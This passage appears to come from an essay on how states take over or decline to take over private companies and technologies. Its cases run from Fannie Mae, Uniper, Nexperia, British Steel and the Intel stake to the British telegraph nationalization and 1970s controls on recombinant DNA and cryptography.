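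The financial terms also make it hard to leave. Before other shareholders can receive anything in a sale or liquidation, the Treasury must first get a sum called the liquidation preference. Under a 2021 agreement the companies may keep their profits to rebuild capital, but the Treasury's claim grows by the same amount. The figures in U.S. Treasury's *Note 7. Investments in Government-Sponsored Enterprises* (2026) show the result (in billions of dollars, for the year to September 2025):

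333.5 + 15.2 (Fannie Mae) + 11.6 (Freddie Mac) = 360.3

So the companies can't earn their way out. The Treasury would have to free them, for example by writing off part of its claim or turning it into ordinary shares. The warrants expire on September 7, 2028, which may push some administration to act.

Officials also have good reason to move carefully. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac stand behind about 70 percent of American home loans, according to *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky* (KIOS, 2026). If investors doubted that the government would support the companies after a sale, they would demand higher returns, and borrowers would pay more. *Trump administration's plan to spin off mortgage giants Fannie and Freddie* (Delouya, 2026) describes a possible solution in which the companies would pay the government for a formal guarantee, but that would also raise costs. President Trump failed to release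 the companies in his first term. On October 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he imagined dealing with their ownership "the next year, the year after", according to *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie* (Mueller, 2026).

Bill Pulte became head of FHFA in 2025, dismissed many of the directors of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and made himself chairman of both companies. KIOS reports that a board member he fired considers this legally dubious because federal law bars the regulator's head from holding office in them. The agency says he has the authority.

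Shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have had more success challenging how the government ran the companies than challenging the takeover itself. In 2012 the Treasury and the companies' regulator changed the terms so that nearly all profits went to the government. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that the regulator had the power to do this, but a jury later found that it had breached its duty of good faith to shareholders. In July 2026 an appeals court upheld a judgment of about $812 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Points To Recent Court Ruling And 2027–28 Ownership Review*.

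### Orders and contracts in the pandemic

Trump declared a national emergency over Covid-19 on March 13, 2020, when hospitals feared running out of ventilators. General Motors was already working with Ventec, a small ventilator maker, to make them at a car parts factory in Kokomo, Indiana. After an argument over price and speed, Trump ordered his health secretary on March 27 to use the Defense Production Act's priority power on General Motors. In April the government signed a $489 million contract for 30,000 ventilators, about $16,300 each, and the company delivered them by the end of August.

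The government decided how many ventilators it wanted and when, but General Motors kept its factory and managers. The order may have sped up the contract, but it did not start the project, and the company would probably have accepted the work without it. In April Trump also invoked the act to keep meat-packing plants open, which suited the companies because it gave them some protection against local closures and lawsuits.

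Spain declared a state of alarm on March 14, 2020, and the next day the health ministry put private hospitals and their staff at the disposal of the regional health authorities. The owners kept their hospitals, although many newspapers called the measure nationalization, and the power ended with the state of alarm on June 21. Judged by who made the main decisions, this was a takeover wherever officials used the power, and one of the shortest in a wealthy democracy since the Second World War.

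Britain's trains lost almost all their passengers, and the private operators faced bankruptcy. From March 2020 the government took on nearly all their revenue and costs and paid them a fee of at most 2 percent of their pre-pandemic costs. Official statisticians then reclassified the operators as part of the public sector, though their owners hadn't changed. Without passengers, the operators had little bargaining power, and their owners got much harsher terms than those of American railroads in 1918, which received rents based on boom-year earnings.

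Lufthansa, the German airline, was also losing money fast. In June 2020 its shareholders approved a rescue worth up to €9 billion, mostly loans and non-voting investment. The state also bought 20 percent of the shares for about €300 million and could raise its stake to just over 25 percent to block a hostile takeover. Heinz Hermann Thiele, the largest shareholder, had objected to the state's stake but gave in shortly before the vote because the alternative was insolvency. The state received two seats on the supervisory board and promised to stay out of daily business.

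The fund that held the shares sold the last of them in September 2022 and made a profit of about €760 million. In May 2023 an EU court annulled the European Commission's approval of the rescue, after a complaint by rival airlines. As in the Starr case, the judges ruled long after the rescue had served its purpose.

### Why vaccines stayed private

Vaccines were the most valuable technology of the pandemic, and no Western government took over a company that made a successful one. The United States instead bought doses in advance, agreeing in July 2020 to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the vaccine worked and regulators allowed its use. Pfizer bore the cost of failure but had a guaranteed buyer if the vaccine succeeded. The government took on more risk with Moderna, a smaller company, paying nearly $1 billion for development and then about $1.5 billion for the first 100 million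 doses.

The priority orders for vaccines caused problems abroad. In spring 2021 the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, complained that American orders were blocking its supply of filters and bags. That June the Biden administration removed the priority from three vaccines that the United States wasn't using.

The US government came closest to a takeover during the pandemic in April 2021, after workers at a contract factory in Baltimore spoiled up to 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. The health department put Johnson & Johnson in charge of production there, so control went to another private company and not to the state. Germany did buy 23 percent of CureVac, a vaccine developer, for €300 million in June 2020, after reports that Trump wanted its work for the United States. The minister responsible said he wouldn't interfere in CureVac's business, and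 the company's first vaccine failed in trials.

Governments had the legal power to take vaccine technology. In 2023 the US Justice Department told a court that the government had used its power over patents to take responsibility for patent claims on the doses Moderna made under its federal contract. The Navy had solved its radio patent problem in much the same way in 1918. Germany and Canada passed laws in March 2020 that made it easier to override patents, but neither used them for a vaccine.

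A wider dispute over patents began in October 2020, when India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) to suspend its rules on patents, trade secrets and other intellectual property for Covid-19 products. Supporters pointed out that the public had paid for much of the research and that rich countries had bought most of the early doses. The drug companies and several European governments replied that patents weren't limiting supply, because only a few companies knew how to make the new vaccines and the ingredients were scarce. The United States backed a waiver for vaccines in May 2021.

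The WTO agreed on a much narrower version in June 2022. It let developing countries make and export vaccines without the patent owner's consent for five years, but it didn't require companies to share their know-how. By then there were more doses than people willing to take them, and the Serum Institute had stopped making its main Covid-19 vaccine six months earlier.

The opponents were mostly right about know-how. The Serum Institute had made more than a billion doses because AstraZeneca licensed its vaccine and taught the institute to produce it. A South African company, Afrigen, copied Moderna's vaccine without help, but early in 2022 it had only laboratory quantities. This suggests that a government that seized the patents would still have needed the companies' scientists and engineers, just as British officials had depended on aircraft makers in the Second World War. The vaccine companies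 were also delivering what governments had ordered. A waiver in 2020 might still have helped, since more factories might have started earlier.

### Gazprom Germania and Uniper

Before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia supplied more than half of Germany's gas. Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, owned a German subsidiary, Gazprom Germania, which traded gas and controlled Germany's largest storage site. On March 31 Gazprom announced that it had given up the subsidiary. It had transferred the company to an obscure Russian firm, which ordered its liquidation.

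On April 4, 2022, the German government used its foreign trade law to make its energy regulator the trustee of Gazprom Germania, because the new owner had not sought the approval it needed. The trustee could give managers orders and dismiss them, but ownership of the shares did not change. In May Russia banned gas sales to the company, which then had to buy gas elsewhere at crisis prices. The state lent it billions and renamed it Securing Energy for Europe (SEFE). In November it wrote Gazprom's shares down to zero and became the sole owner.

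Germany took control of Gazprom Germania because a hostile government had owned the company and seemed ready to destroy it. Unlike the banks, the company was not about to fail for lack of money when the state first intervened. The case is closer to the American seizure of German companies in the world wars, although Germany was not at war.

Uniper, Germany's largest gas trader, was failing commercially. It had promised to deliver gas at agreed prices and depended on Russia for much of it. If a trader has sold gas at €30 per megawatt-hour and has to buy replacements at €130, it loses €1 billion on every 10 million megawatt-hours. Uniper lost around €19 billion in 2022, according to Sachwert Magazin's *Uniper-Verkauf wird zum Milliardentest für den Staat*. dpa-AFX's *Energiekonzern zu verkaufen* (2026) reports that Uniper's collapse would have endangered supplies to about 1,000 municipal utilities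 and industrial companies.

As with Northern Rock, ministers tried less drastic measures first. In July 2022 they offered to lend Uniper money and buy a 30 percent stake. In August they announced a charge on all gas users that would have covered most of the traders' extra costs, but dropped it at the end of September. By then they had agreed to buy out Uniper's main owner, the Finnish company Fortum, at €1.70 a share, and the deal closed in December. Fortum lost billions, but it got back money it had lent to Uniper.

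In May, Germany's parliament had already amended a 1975 energy security law, passed in response to the 1973 oil crisis, to allow trusteeships and, as a last resort, expropriation. It thus adapted a law from an earlier emergency, much as Roosevelt had drawn on the transport act of 1916.

The European Commission allowed the Uniper rescue on condition that Germany cut its holding to 25 percent plus one share by the end of 2028. In May 2026 the finance ministry advertised the company for sale in the *Financial Times*. Steitz's Reuters report from November 14, *Brookfield, CPPIB consortium enters next round in Uniper sales process, sources say*, describes a second round of bidding that includes a Canadian pension fund and the Norwegian energy company Equinor. The deal could value Uniper at up to €14 billion. At that price the state would receive about €10.4 billion for the 74 percent on offer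 and keep a quarter worth about €3.5 billion, which together would roughly equal the €13.5 billion it spent on the rescue.

The government intends to keep the full 25 percent plus one share, which would let it veto major changes. Advisers have also considered merging Uniper with SEFE, which is likely to be sold in a similar way, according to Insider.gr's *Η Γερμανία ξεκινά την ιδιωτικοποίηση της Uniper*.

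### How quickly states went in and came out

| Case | Speed of entry | Exit | State's position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Rock | 5 months after the run | Bank sold January 2012, after almost 4 years | None |
| RBS | 8 weeks from the cash crisis to a majority stake | May 2025, after more than 16 years | None |
| AIG | Days | December 2012, after 4 years | None |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | 38 days after the new law | None after 18 years | Full control, preferred stock and warrants |
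| Spanish private hospitals | 1 day after the state of alarm | June 2020, after 3 months | None |
| Lufthansa (20 percent stake) | 3 to 4 months after flights collapsed | September 2022, after 2 years | None |
| Gazprom Germania (SEFE) | 4 days to control, 7 months to ownership | Sale expected | Sole owner |
| Uniper | 6 months after Russia first cut deliveries | Majority due for sale by the end of 2028 | 99.12 percent |

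War was not necessary for these takeovers. The pandemic was a worse emergency than the other two by most measures but led to few takeovers, so the scale of an emergency doesn't predict them very well. The banks, AIG and Uniper were all unable to pay their debts, and other people depended on them. The state wanted their services to continue and had no particular interest in their technology. These cases are therefore weak evidence about what a state would do with a profitable company whose technology it wanted. The vaccine makers are a better guide to that.

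The table also gives little support to the idea that states release companies once the emergency ends. Markets had calmed long before the state sold RBS, and ministers held on partly because selling early would have meant admitting a large loss. A fixed legal event triggered the return of the Spanish hospitals, and Uniper is for sale as an outside regulator's deadline approaches. Nobody set a deadline for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and their conservatorship has outlasted the crisis by well over a decade.

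## Takeovers in peacetime, from the British telegraph to Nexperia

Britain nationalized its inland telegraphs in 1870 and its telephones in 1912, when there was no war, financial panic or other emergency. Both networks worked and made money, so these purchases are hard to reconcile with the claim that states leave working technologies alone in calm years. The recent cases are less clear. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of the chipmaker Nexperia, the British government did the same with British Steel, and the US government took a stake in Intel. None of the three countries was fighting a major war, but the Dutch and British ministers said they had to act quickly.

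### The telegraph companies, 1868 to 1870

In the 1860s a few private companies sent Britain's telegrams. They built lines where they expected a profit, so many districts had no telegraph office, and in some large towns the office was on the outskirts. Frank Scudamore, a senior Post Office official, wanted the Post Office to buy the companies and offer the service at one price across the country. Reformers pointed to Belgium and Switzerland, where the state already ran the telegraphs.

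George Ward Hunt, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, defended the plan to buy the telegraph companies in a July 1868 debate recorded in Hansard. The companies had warned that lines to remote places would never pay. Their managers admitted to a committee of MPs that they meant the lines wouldn't pay for a private company, which needed new offices and clerks and had to earn a good dividend. The Post Office already had offices and clerks in those places. Newspaper owners also supported the purchase, because the companies decided which news to collect and send.

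The companies refused the government's first offer. After the House of Commons approved the bill in principle, they agreed to sell for twenty times their annual net profit. At that price the government would earn 5 percent a year even if profits stayed level, and Hunt assumed it could borrow at 3.5 percent. Profits were growing by about 10 percent a year. Burleson later made much the same argument about cheap government borrowing when he wanted to buy the American telephone system.

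The owners had little choice about selling. In *The Government and the Telegraphs*, a representative of the largest company protested that the government would force an unwilling seller into arbitration and appoint the arbitrator itself, which he called "without precedent". The *Telegraph Act 1869* settled the price for six companies at £5,715,048 and let the Treasury borrow up to £7 million to cover all the costs.

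Hunt had not planned a legal monopoly. The committee had voted six to one against it, because it thought the possibility of competition would keep the Post Office efficient. In 1869, after the Liberals had replaced the Conservatives in government, Parliament gave the Post Office the exclusive right to send telegrams for money within the country. The act's stated reason was "to protect the public revenue". The state had agreed to pay nearly £6 million and did not want new companies taking its customers.

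The Post Office took over the lines on January 28, 1870, according to *Postal Telegraphs* in Grace's Guide. It extended the service as promised but did not make the expected profits. Scudamore had expected running costs to take a little over half of revenue, but they averaged more than 90 percent over the following decades. The network was bigger than the companies' had been, and newspapers paid very low rates. The railway companies, which had their own rights in the telegraph business, eventually received about three times the £700,000 that officials had estimated.

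### The National Telephone Company, 1912

The telegraph monopoly later gave the state power over the telephone. In 1880 a court ruled that a telephone call was legally a telegram, so telephone companies could operate only with a license from the Postmaster General. Most of them merged into the National Telephone Company. According to AIM25, an archive catalog, the Post Office bought the company's long-distance lines in 1896. In 1905 it agreed to buy the rest when the company's license ran out in 1911.

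The British state took over the telephone system on January 1, 1912, then spent a year arguing with the telephone company about the price. The Spectator (1913) explained that the government had to pay for the equipment but not for goodwill, the value of a business's customers and future profits. The company claimed £20 million, and the tribunal awarded about £12.5 million. The company's stock fell from £130 to £109, according to *Telephone Transfer* (Rangitikei Advocate and Manawatu Argus, 1913). The telegraph companies had done better because the state paid them for future profits, while the telephone company had no right to any profits after 1911.

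Larson's *Parliament Nationalizes the British Telephone System* (2023) describes many decades of rancorous discussion before the purchase, which was far from an emergency measure. Ideology doesn't explain it well either, since a Conservative government signed the 1905 agreement and a Liberal one carried it out.

Like Britain, most major countries built or bought their public telephone systems in peacetime. The United States was the exception. Its takeover of 1918 is a famous example of a state using a war to seize a technology, but it lasted only a year. The British state kept its telephones until it sold most of British Telecom in 1984.

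### Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes simple, cheap chips used in almost every car. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2018, and Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, became Nexperia's chief executive. In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on an export blacklist. On September 29, 2025, it extended the blacklist to companies at least half owned by a listed company, which included Nexperia.

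The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, took control of Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, a Cold War law from 1952. For up to a year, his order barred the company from moving assets, changing its operations or replacing staff without his approval. Wingtech kept its shares. According to IO+'s *Dutch court orders investigation over Nexperia's conduct* (2026), Karremans feared that Europe would lose critical knowledge and factories. The government said it wanted to keep Nexperia's products available in an emergency.

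Nexperia's European managers had meanwhile gone to the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes. They alleged, among other things, that Zhang had placed large orders with another company he owned. In early October the court suspended him and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under a temporary administrator. In February 2026 it ordered a full investigation. According to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*, the judges saw signs that Zhang had changed strategy under the threat of sanctions without consulting colleagues. They also found that the company had stopped honoring its agreements with the economy ministry, so the state had evidently tried milder measures first.

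China responded on October 4 by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which finished about 70 percent of the company's chips. Honda had to stop making some cars, and Mercedes-Benz looked for other suppliers. China lifted the ban after President Trump met President Xi at the end of October. On November 19 Karremans suspended his order, calling the suspension a "show of goodwill".

Karremans's order was meant to prevent a shortage but helped to cause one. He may still have been right that waiting was dangerous, since nobody knows what Zhang would have moved out of Europe. But the 1952 law was meant for emergencies, and the situation in September 2025 did not fit that description well, because Nexperia was still delivering chips and the government was worried about a later shortage.

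The suspension did not return control of Nexperia to Wingtech, because the court's measures rest on ordinary company law and stayed in force. Nexperia's Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made, to the Chinese plant, and the two sides now work against each other. Li (2026), in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, reports that Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three others.

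In November 2026 the court ordered Wingtech to drop some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million. *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that Wingtech will appeal and considers the ruling to have no effect in China. The court-appointed officials now plan to ask investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

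Nexperia would count as released after seven weeks, but more than a year later its owner, Wingtech, still can't run it. It is debatable whether this is still a state takeover. The judges acted at the request of Nexperia's own managers and don't answer to the minister, but without their intervention Wingtech would have regained control when he backed down.

### British Steel

The British government had a real deadline in April 2025, because the last two blast furnaces in Britain, at British Steel's Scunthorpe works, were about to run out of raw materials, and a blast furnace that goes cold may never restart. Jingye, another Chinese company, had bought British Steel in 2020 for £70 million and promised to invest £1.2 billion over ten years, according to Outlook India's *Why Britain's Steel Nationalisation Is Triggering A Diplomatic Row With China*. In March 2025 Jingye began consulting on closing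 the works, which it said lost £700,000 a day.

Ministers recalled Parliament on Saturday, April 12, and both houses passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act that day. The act let ministers direct the company's operations and secure its raw materials while Jingye remained the owner. The National Audit Office found that keeping the works open cost the state about £1.3 million a day, nearly twice the loss Jingye had claimed, according to Eastern Eye's *Why the UK has taken British Steel back into public ownership* (2026). By May 2026 the government had provided £484 million.

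The state took ownership of British Steel on July 16, 2026, when there was no comparable emergency. Ministers had spent more than a year looking for a long-term solution and had failed to agree on terms with Jingye. They introduced a nationalization bill in May, and Parliament spent two months on it. According to the Department for Business and Trade's *Bill that could nationalise British Steel takes first step through Parliament*, the bill would let ministers nationalize steel companies if they met a public interest test. The 2025 emergency had led to this power, but ministers could use it without another emergency.

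The first intervention also made the second more likely, because after spending nearly half a billion pounds to keep the furnaces burning, ministers would have found it very hard to let them go out. Higgs's ratchet effect usually refers to the growth of a whole government, but something similar seems to have happened here in a single company.

An independent assessor will decide what compensation, if any, Jingye gets. The company called the compensation on offer "virtually zero" in a statement on its WeChat account, according to Global Times' *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026). Jingye has also begun consultations under the investment treaty between China and the UK.

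### The Intel stake

The American government acquired its 9.9 percent of Intel in about two weeks. On August 7, 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China (Fortune, 2025). Tan met Trump at the White House four days later. Trump has said he told Tan that the United States should be given 10 percent of the company (Tom's Hardware, *Lawsuit alleges Trump strong-armed Intel*). Intel signed the agreement on August 22.

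Intel announced that the government would invest $8.9 billion in the company at $20.47 a share, but Intel had already won all of this money in grants. About $5.7 billion was for building factories under the CHIPS Act, and $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military. Trump said the shares had cost the country nothing. In return for the shares, the Commerce Department dropped the construction milestones Intel would have had to meet before receiving the $5.7 billion.

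The 9.9 percent also includes shares the government doesn't yet hold. *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that Intel issued about 275 million of the 433 million shares at closing and releases the rest as Secure Enclave payments arrive. By late September 2026 it had released another 24 million.

Documents from a shareholder's lawsuit suggest Intel had little room to refuse. Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, reports that a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to mistake the call for a negotiation. The board's minutes record that the directors found the terms unattractive, but approved them two days later. The shareholder calls this extortion. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won the immediate release of the grants. A judge is due to hear the case on December 10, 2026.

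No emergency explains the Intel deal. Intel was short of cash, which made it easy to pressure, but it was not about to collapse, and Trump used no emergency power. His leverage was the money that officials could withhold. The legal basis for owning the shares is doubtful. Four federal agencies hold such stakes, and Asianet Newsable's *Washington Has Quietly Built A Stock Portfolio That Nobody Can Size* reports that only one of them has clear authority from Congress to do so, and it is not the Commerce Department.

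The government's stake in Intel gives it so little control that it hardly counts as a takeover. The Commerce Department generally has to vote as the board recommends, which protects the directors from shareholders who oppose them. Demanding Tan's resignation was a more direct attempt to control the company than taking the stake. Officials had a similar influence at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, in November 2026, when its board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive and said that senior US officials had helped convince it that his return posed no national security risk.

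### Rivalry between states as a substitute for war

All three recent cases involved China, since Nexperia and British Steel had Chinese owners and Trump attacked Tan over his Chinese investments. Britain's business secretary, Peter Kyle, said that without Scunthorpe the country would become "entirely dependent on global supply", according to Legit.ng's *British Steel Nationalisation Sparks Compensation Battle with Chinese Firm*. China's export ban on Nexperia's chips showed that such dependence could be dangerous even in peacetime. Governments have acted on the expectation of war before, as Germany and France did with their aircraft makers in the 1930s.

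Rivalry explains less of the British and American cases than it first seems to. After the steel takeover, ministers in London said they were still open to Chinese investment. When British Steel collapsed under a British owner in 2019, the state paid to keep it running until Jingye bought it. Ministers would probably have stepped in at Scunthorpe whoever owned it, because 2,700 jobs and Britain's last blast furnaces were at stake.

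Rivalry with China helps explain why Congress subsidized chip factories in 2022, but not why the government later wanted shares in Intel in return. reporter.gr's *Χάσετ* reports that Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, cited the unusual size of the CHIPS Act spending and Trump's wish for a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, as reasons for the stake. Hassett expected more such deals in other industries.

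Nexperia is the best evidence that rivalry can replace war as a reason for a takeover, because the company was functioning and its owner's nationality was central to the dispute. Although rivalry was the motive, the Dutch government had tolerated Wingtech's ownership for years. Karremans acted when the American rule changed and Zhang seemed about to move production and dismiss the European managers.

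A rival can also retaliate in ways that a wartime enemy often can't. The United States had already stopped trading with Germany when it seized Merck during the First World War, so it had few German supplies left to lose. When the Netherlands took control of Nexperia, which depended on a factory in China, European carmakers ran short of chips within weeks. Rivalry gave Karremans a reason to take over the company, but because of China's hold on the supply chain, keeping control hurt European carmakers.

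## Dangerous technologies that governments left in private hands

The Dutch government took over Nexperia to prevent a future shortage. Governments seldom act that early to control a dangerous technology. In the second half of the 1970s, with no war on, American officials worried about two inventions from university laboratories. Biologists had learned to move genes between species, and computer scientists had published ciphers that intelligence agencies might not be able to break. Officials considered strict controls on both and mostly settled for voluntary rules.

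### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1980

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, working in California, put such molecules into bacteria, which copied them as they multiplied. Biologists soon saw a risk that someone might put genes from a cancer virus into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and infect people by accident.

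In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to put off the riskiest recombinant DNA experiments. Researchers kept to the pause, although nobody could have punished them for breaking it. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and agreed on temporary rules. Most experiments could resume under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated danger. The scientists hoped that their own rules would persuade Congress not to legislate, according to Leung's 2019 doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* The law article *Germ Line Gene Editing* recounts that Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they were making public policy in private. His 1975 bill for a commission to study the subject failed in the Senate.

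The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that paid for most recombinant DNA research, issued detailed guidelines for it on June 23, 1976. They required secure laboratories for the riskier work and, according to Environmental Law Reporter (1977), weakened strains of E. coli that were unlikely to survive outside. Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, stresses in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that these were guidelines and not regulations, with more "shoulds" than "shalls". The NIH could withhold grants from a laboratory that did not follow them, but it had no power over a company that paid for its own experiments.

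Early in 1977, a federal law to close this gap seemed almost certain. A committee of federal agencies reviewed the existing statutes and concluded that only a new one could cover all the research. Environmental Law Reporter wrote that only the law's scope and strictness were still in doubt. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had persuaded Harvard and MIT to suspend some of the work after Alfred Vellucci, a local politician, warned that a "Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory. In February the council let them resume under rules only slightly stricter than NIH's, according to Time's *Doomsday*.

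Fredrickson counts 12 bills in that Congress and Leung counts 16, but none passed. Kennedy's bill would have set up an independent commission to regulate the research. Biologists had paid little attention to Congress until February 1977, when Fredrickson's agency invited leading scientists to read passages from the proposed laws, including those setting heavy penalties. That June, 137 delegates to a scientific conference signed a letter against Kennedy's bill, according to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. The journalist Walter Sullivan found it ironic that some of the scientists who had first raised the alarm were now trying to prevent the strictest provisions.

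The scientists had good reasons to change their minds. Infection specialists, whom the drafters of the guidelines had mostly failed to consult, thought the laboratory strain of E. coli was unlikely to start an epidemic. But the scientists also had a stake in the result, and Leung reports that they withdrew earlier warnings as part of their lobbying. Congress lost interest during 1978. The revised guidelines of January 1979 exempted many experiments, and the health secretary asked agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration to use their existing powers to extend the rules to private companies.

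Even the toughest bills would have regulated laboratories that stayed in private or university hands. None would have put the technology under government ownership, the way Congress had with fission in 1946. By 1980 investors had put about $600 million into small genetic engineering companies.

### Cryptography, 1976 to 1982

Cryptography is the science of making codes and ciphers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had little competition in the field until the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. With tiny numbers, it works like this:

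1. The two people, Ann and Bob, openly agree on the numbers 11 and 2.
2. Ann secretly picks 3. She computes 2³ = 8, divides by 11 and sends the remainder, 8.
3. Bob secretly picks 4. He computes 2⁴ = 16, divides by 11 and sends the remainder, 5.
4. Ann raises Bob's 5 to her secret power: 5³ = 125, which leaves 4 when divided by 11.
5. Bob raises Ann's 8 to his: 8⁴ = 4,096, which also leaves 4.

Both now have the key, 4, without having sent it. An eavesdropper who saw the 8 and the 5 would have to work out the secret powers, which is easy with 11 but impractical with a prime number hundreds of digits long. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) reports in Stanford's alumni magazine that the NSA considered the technique classified but acknowledged that the two men had found it without any secret material. Because the whole method fits on a page, the government couldn't seize it as it had seized factories.

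In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the professional society that had published Hellman's work, warning that articles on encryption might break the law on arms exports. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but advised Hellman to present his students' papers himself at a conference that October, because the university could defend a professor more easily than students. The government took no action. A Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

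*Regulating Contested Reality*, in Technology's Stories, explains that the NSA had no power to regulate outsiders, so it worked through the Defense Department and the Patent Office. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must keep an application secret if the head of a defense agency believes that publishing it would harm national security. In the spring of 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for an encryption device, with a threat of two years in prison. A group of inventors in Seattle got one for a cheap voice scrambler. They took their story to the journal Science, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*, and the government lifted both orders within months. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the Davida order a bureaucratic mistake. He had approved the Seattle order himself, because his reviewers disagreed and he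 thought doubts should be settled in favor of security.

Secrecy orders began as a wartime power but stayed in use after the wars ended. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), Congress first authorized them in 1917 and in 1951 let them last for the duration of President Truman's emergency over Korea, plus six months. That emergency did not end until the 1970s, so agencies could keep inventions secret for 27 years without review. More than 4,000 orders were still in force in 1978. But the 1951 act covered only patent applications, and Inman acknowledged that Davida could have published his idea in a journal without risking an order.

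Inman wanted a law like the Atomic Energy Act, which made nuclear data secret automatically. The NSA's own history says his draft bill was "dead on arrival" because Congress and President Carter wanted fewer military controls on trade and research. In December 1980 the House committee found no law or policy that gave the agency control over cryptographic research, and it doubted that the Constitution would allow one.

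The NSA settled for a voluntary arrangement. From the early 1980s, researchers could send it their papers before publication and were free to ignore the changes it suggested. Mitchel Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that the agency had reviewed about 46 papers, objected to two, and settled both cases with the researchers. The NSA still worried that a major discovery might slip through. The arrangement lasted about ten years and collapsed as more people found uses for cryptography.

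The NSA had more influence over the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that IBM designed, the government adopted for its own computers, and banks came to use widely. IBM had planned a key of 64 bits (binary digits), the NSA wanted 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so the compromise made a search of every key 2⁸ = 256 times faster than under IBM's plan. A 48-bit key would have made it 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times faster. In 1979 Inman publicly denied that his agency had weakened the standard, but Corrigan-Gibbs calls his statements misleading at best.

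### The Clipper chip and the export rules

By the early 1990s, companies wanted strong encryption for telephones and computers. The US government classed it as a munition, so exporting it required a license, and companies could easily get one only for products with weak keys, usually 40 bits. The restriction also affected Americans, since few companies wanted to make separate versions for home and abroad.

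In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. The NSA designed its cipher and kept it secret. Its 80-bit key made it much stronger than the standard banks used, but each chip also had its own built-in key, and two government agencies would each hold half of that key. Police with legal authority to tap a call could get both halves and listen. Companies didn't have to use the chip, but officials hoped federal purchases would make it the norm.

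Civil liberties groups and software companies attacked the Clipper chip plan. Foreign customers had no reason to buy a telephone whose calls American officials could decrypt, and anyone who wanted privacy could get free encryption software. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could trick the chip into encrypting a call without giving the police working access. The chip relied on a 16-bit check to prevent this, so a computer could find a fake value that passed after about 65,000 tries. Hardly anyone outside the government bought the chip, and the administration gave up on it within a few years.

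In 1996 President Clinton loosened the export rules on commercial encryption by moving it from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's milder controls. Two years later a civil liberties group built a machine for about $250,000 that broke a message encrypted with the 56-bit standard in under three days. American companies were also losing sales to foreign ones that could offer longer keys. In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export most retail encryption products, with keys of any length, after a single technical review.

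### Why officials held back

In both cases experts disagreed about the danger. A senator who voted for Kennedy's commission in 1978 would have overruled many of the biologists who had asked for caution in 1974. The cryptographers never accepted that their work was mainly dangerous. Hellman argued that weak commercial codes themselves threatened national security, and decades later Inman came to share Hellman's worry about private computer systems. Doubt had also slowed early American work on fission.

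Precaution imposes immediate burdens, while the accidents it prevents go unseen. A strict law in 1977 would have set known researchers and companies back by years, but no voter would have thanked Congress for an epidemic that didn't start. The best evidence for this pattern comes from a 2009 study of natural disasters and American elections, in which the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, although a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Even successful caution can look foolish afterwards, and Fredrickson thought that people might one day regard the DNA affair as a social aberration.

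Officials also lacked the legal authority to take over these technologies. NIH could attach conditions only to its own grants, and the NSA's strongest available power was a wartime one that covered only patents. After the Supreme Court's 1952 steel ruling, a president who took control without Congress's approval would probably have lost in court. The lack of authority seems to have mattered more for cryptography than for DNA, since Congress could easily have passed a DNA law if enough members had wanted one.

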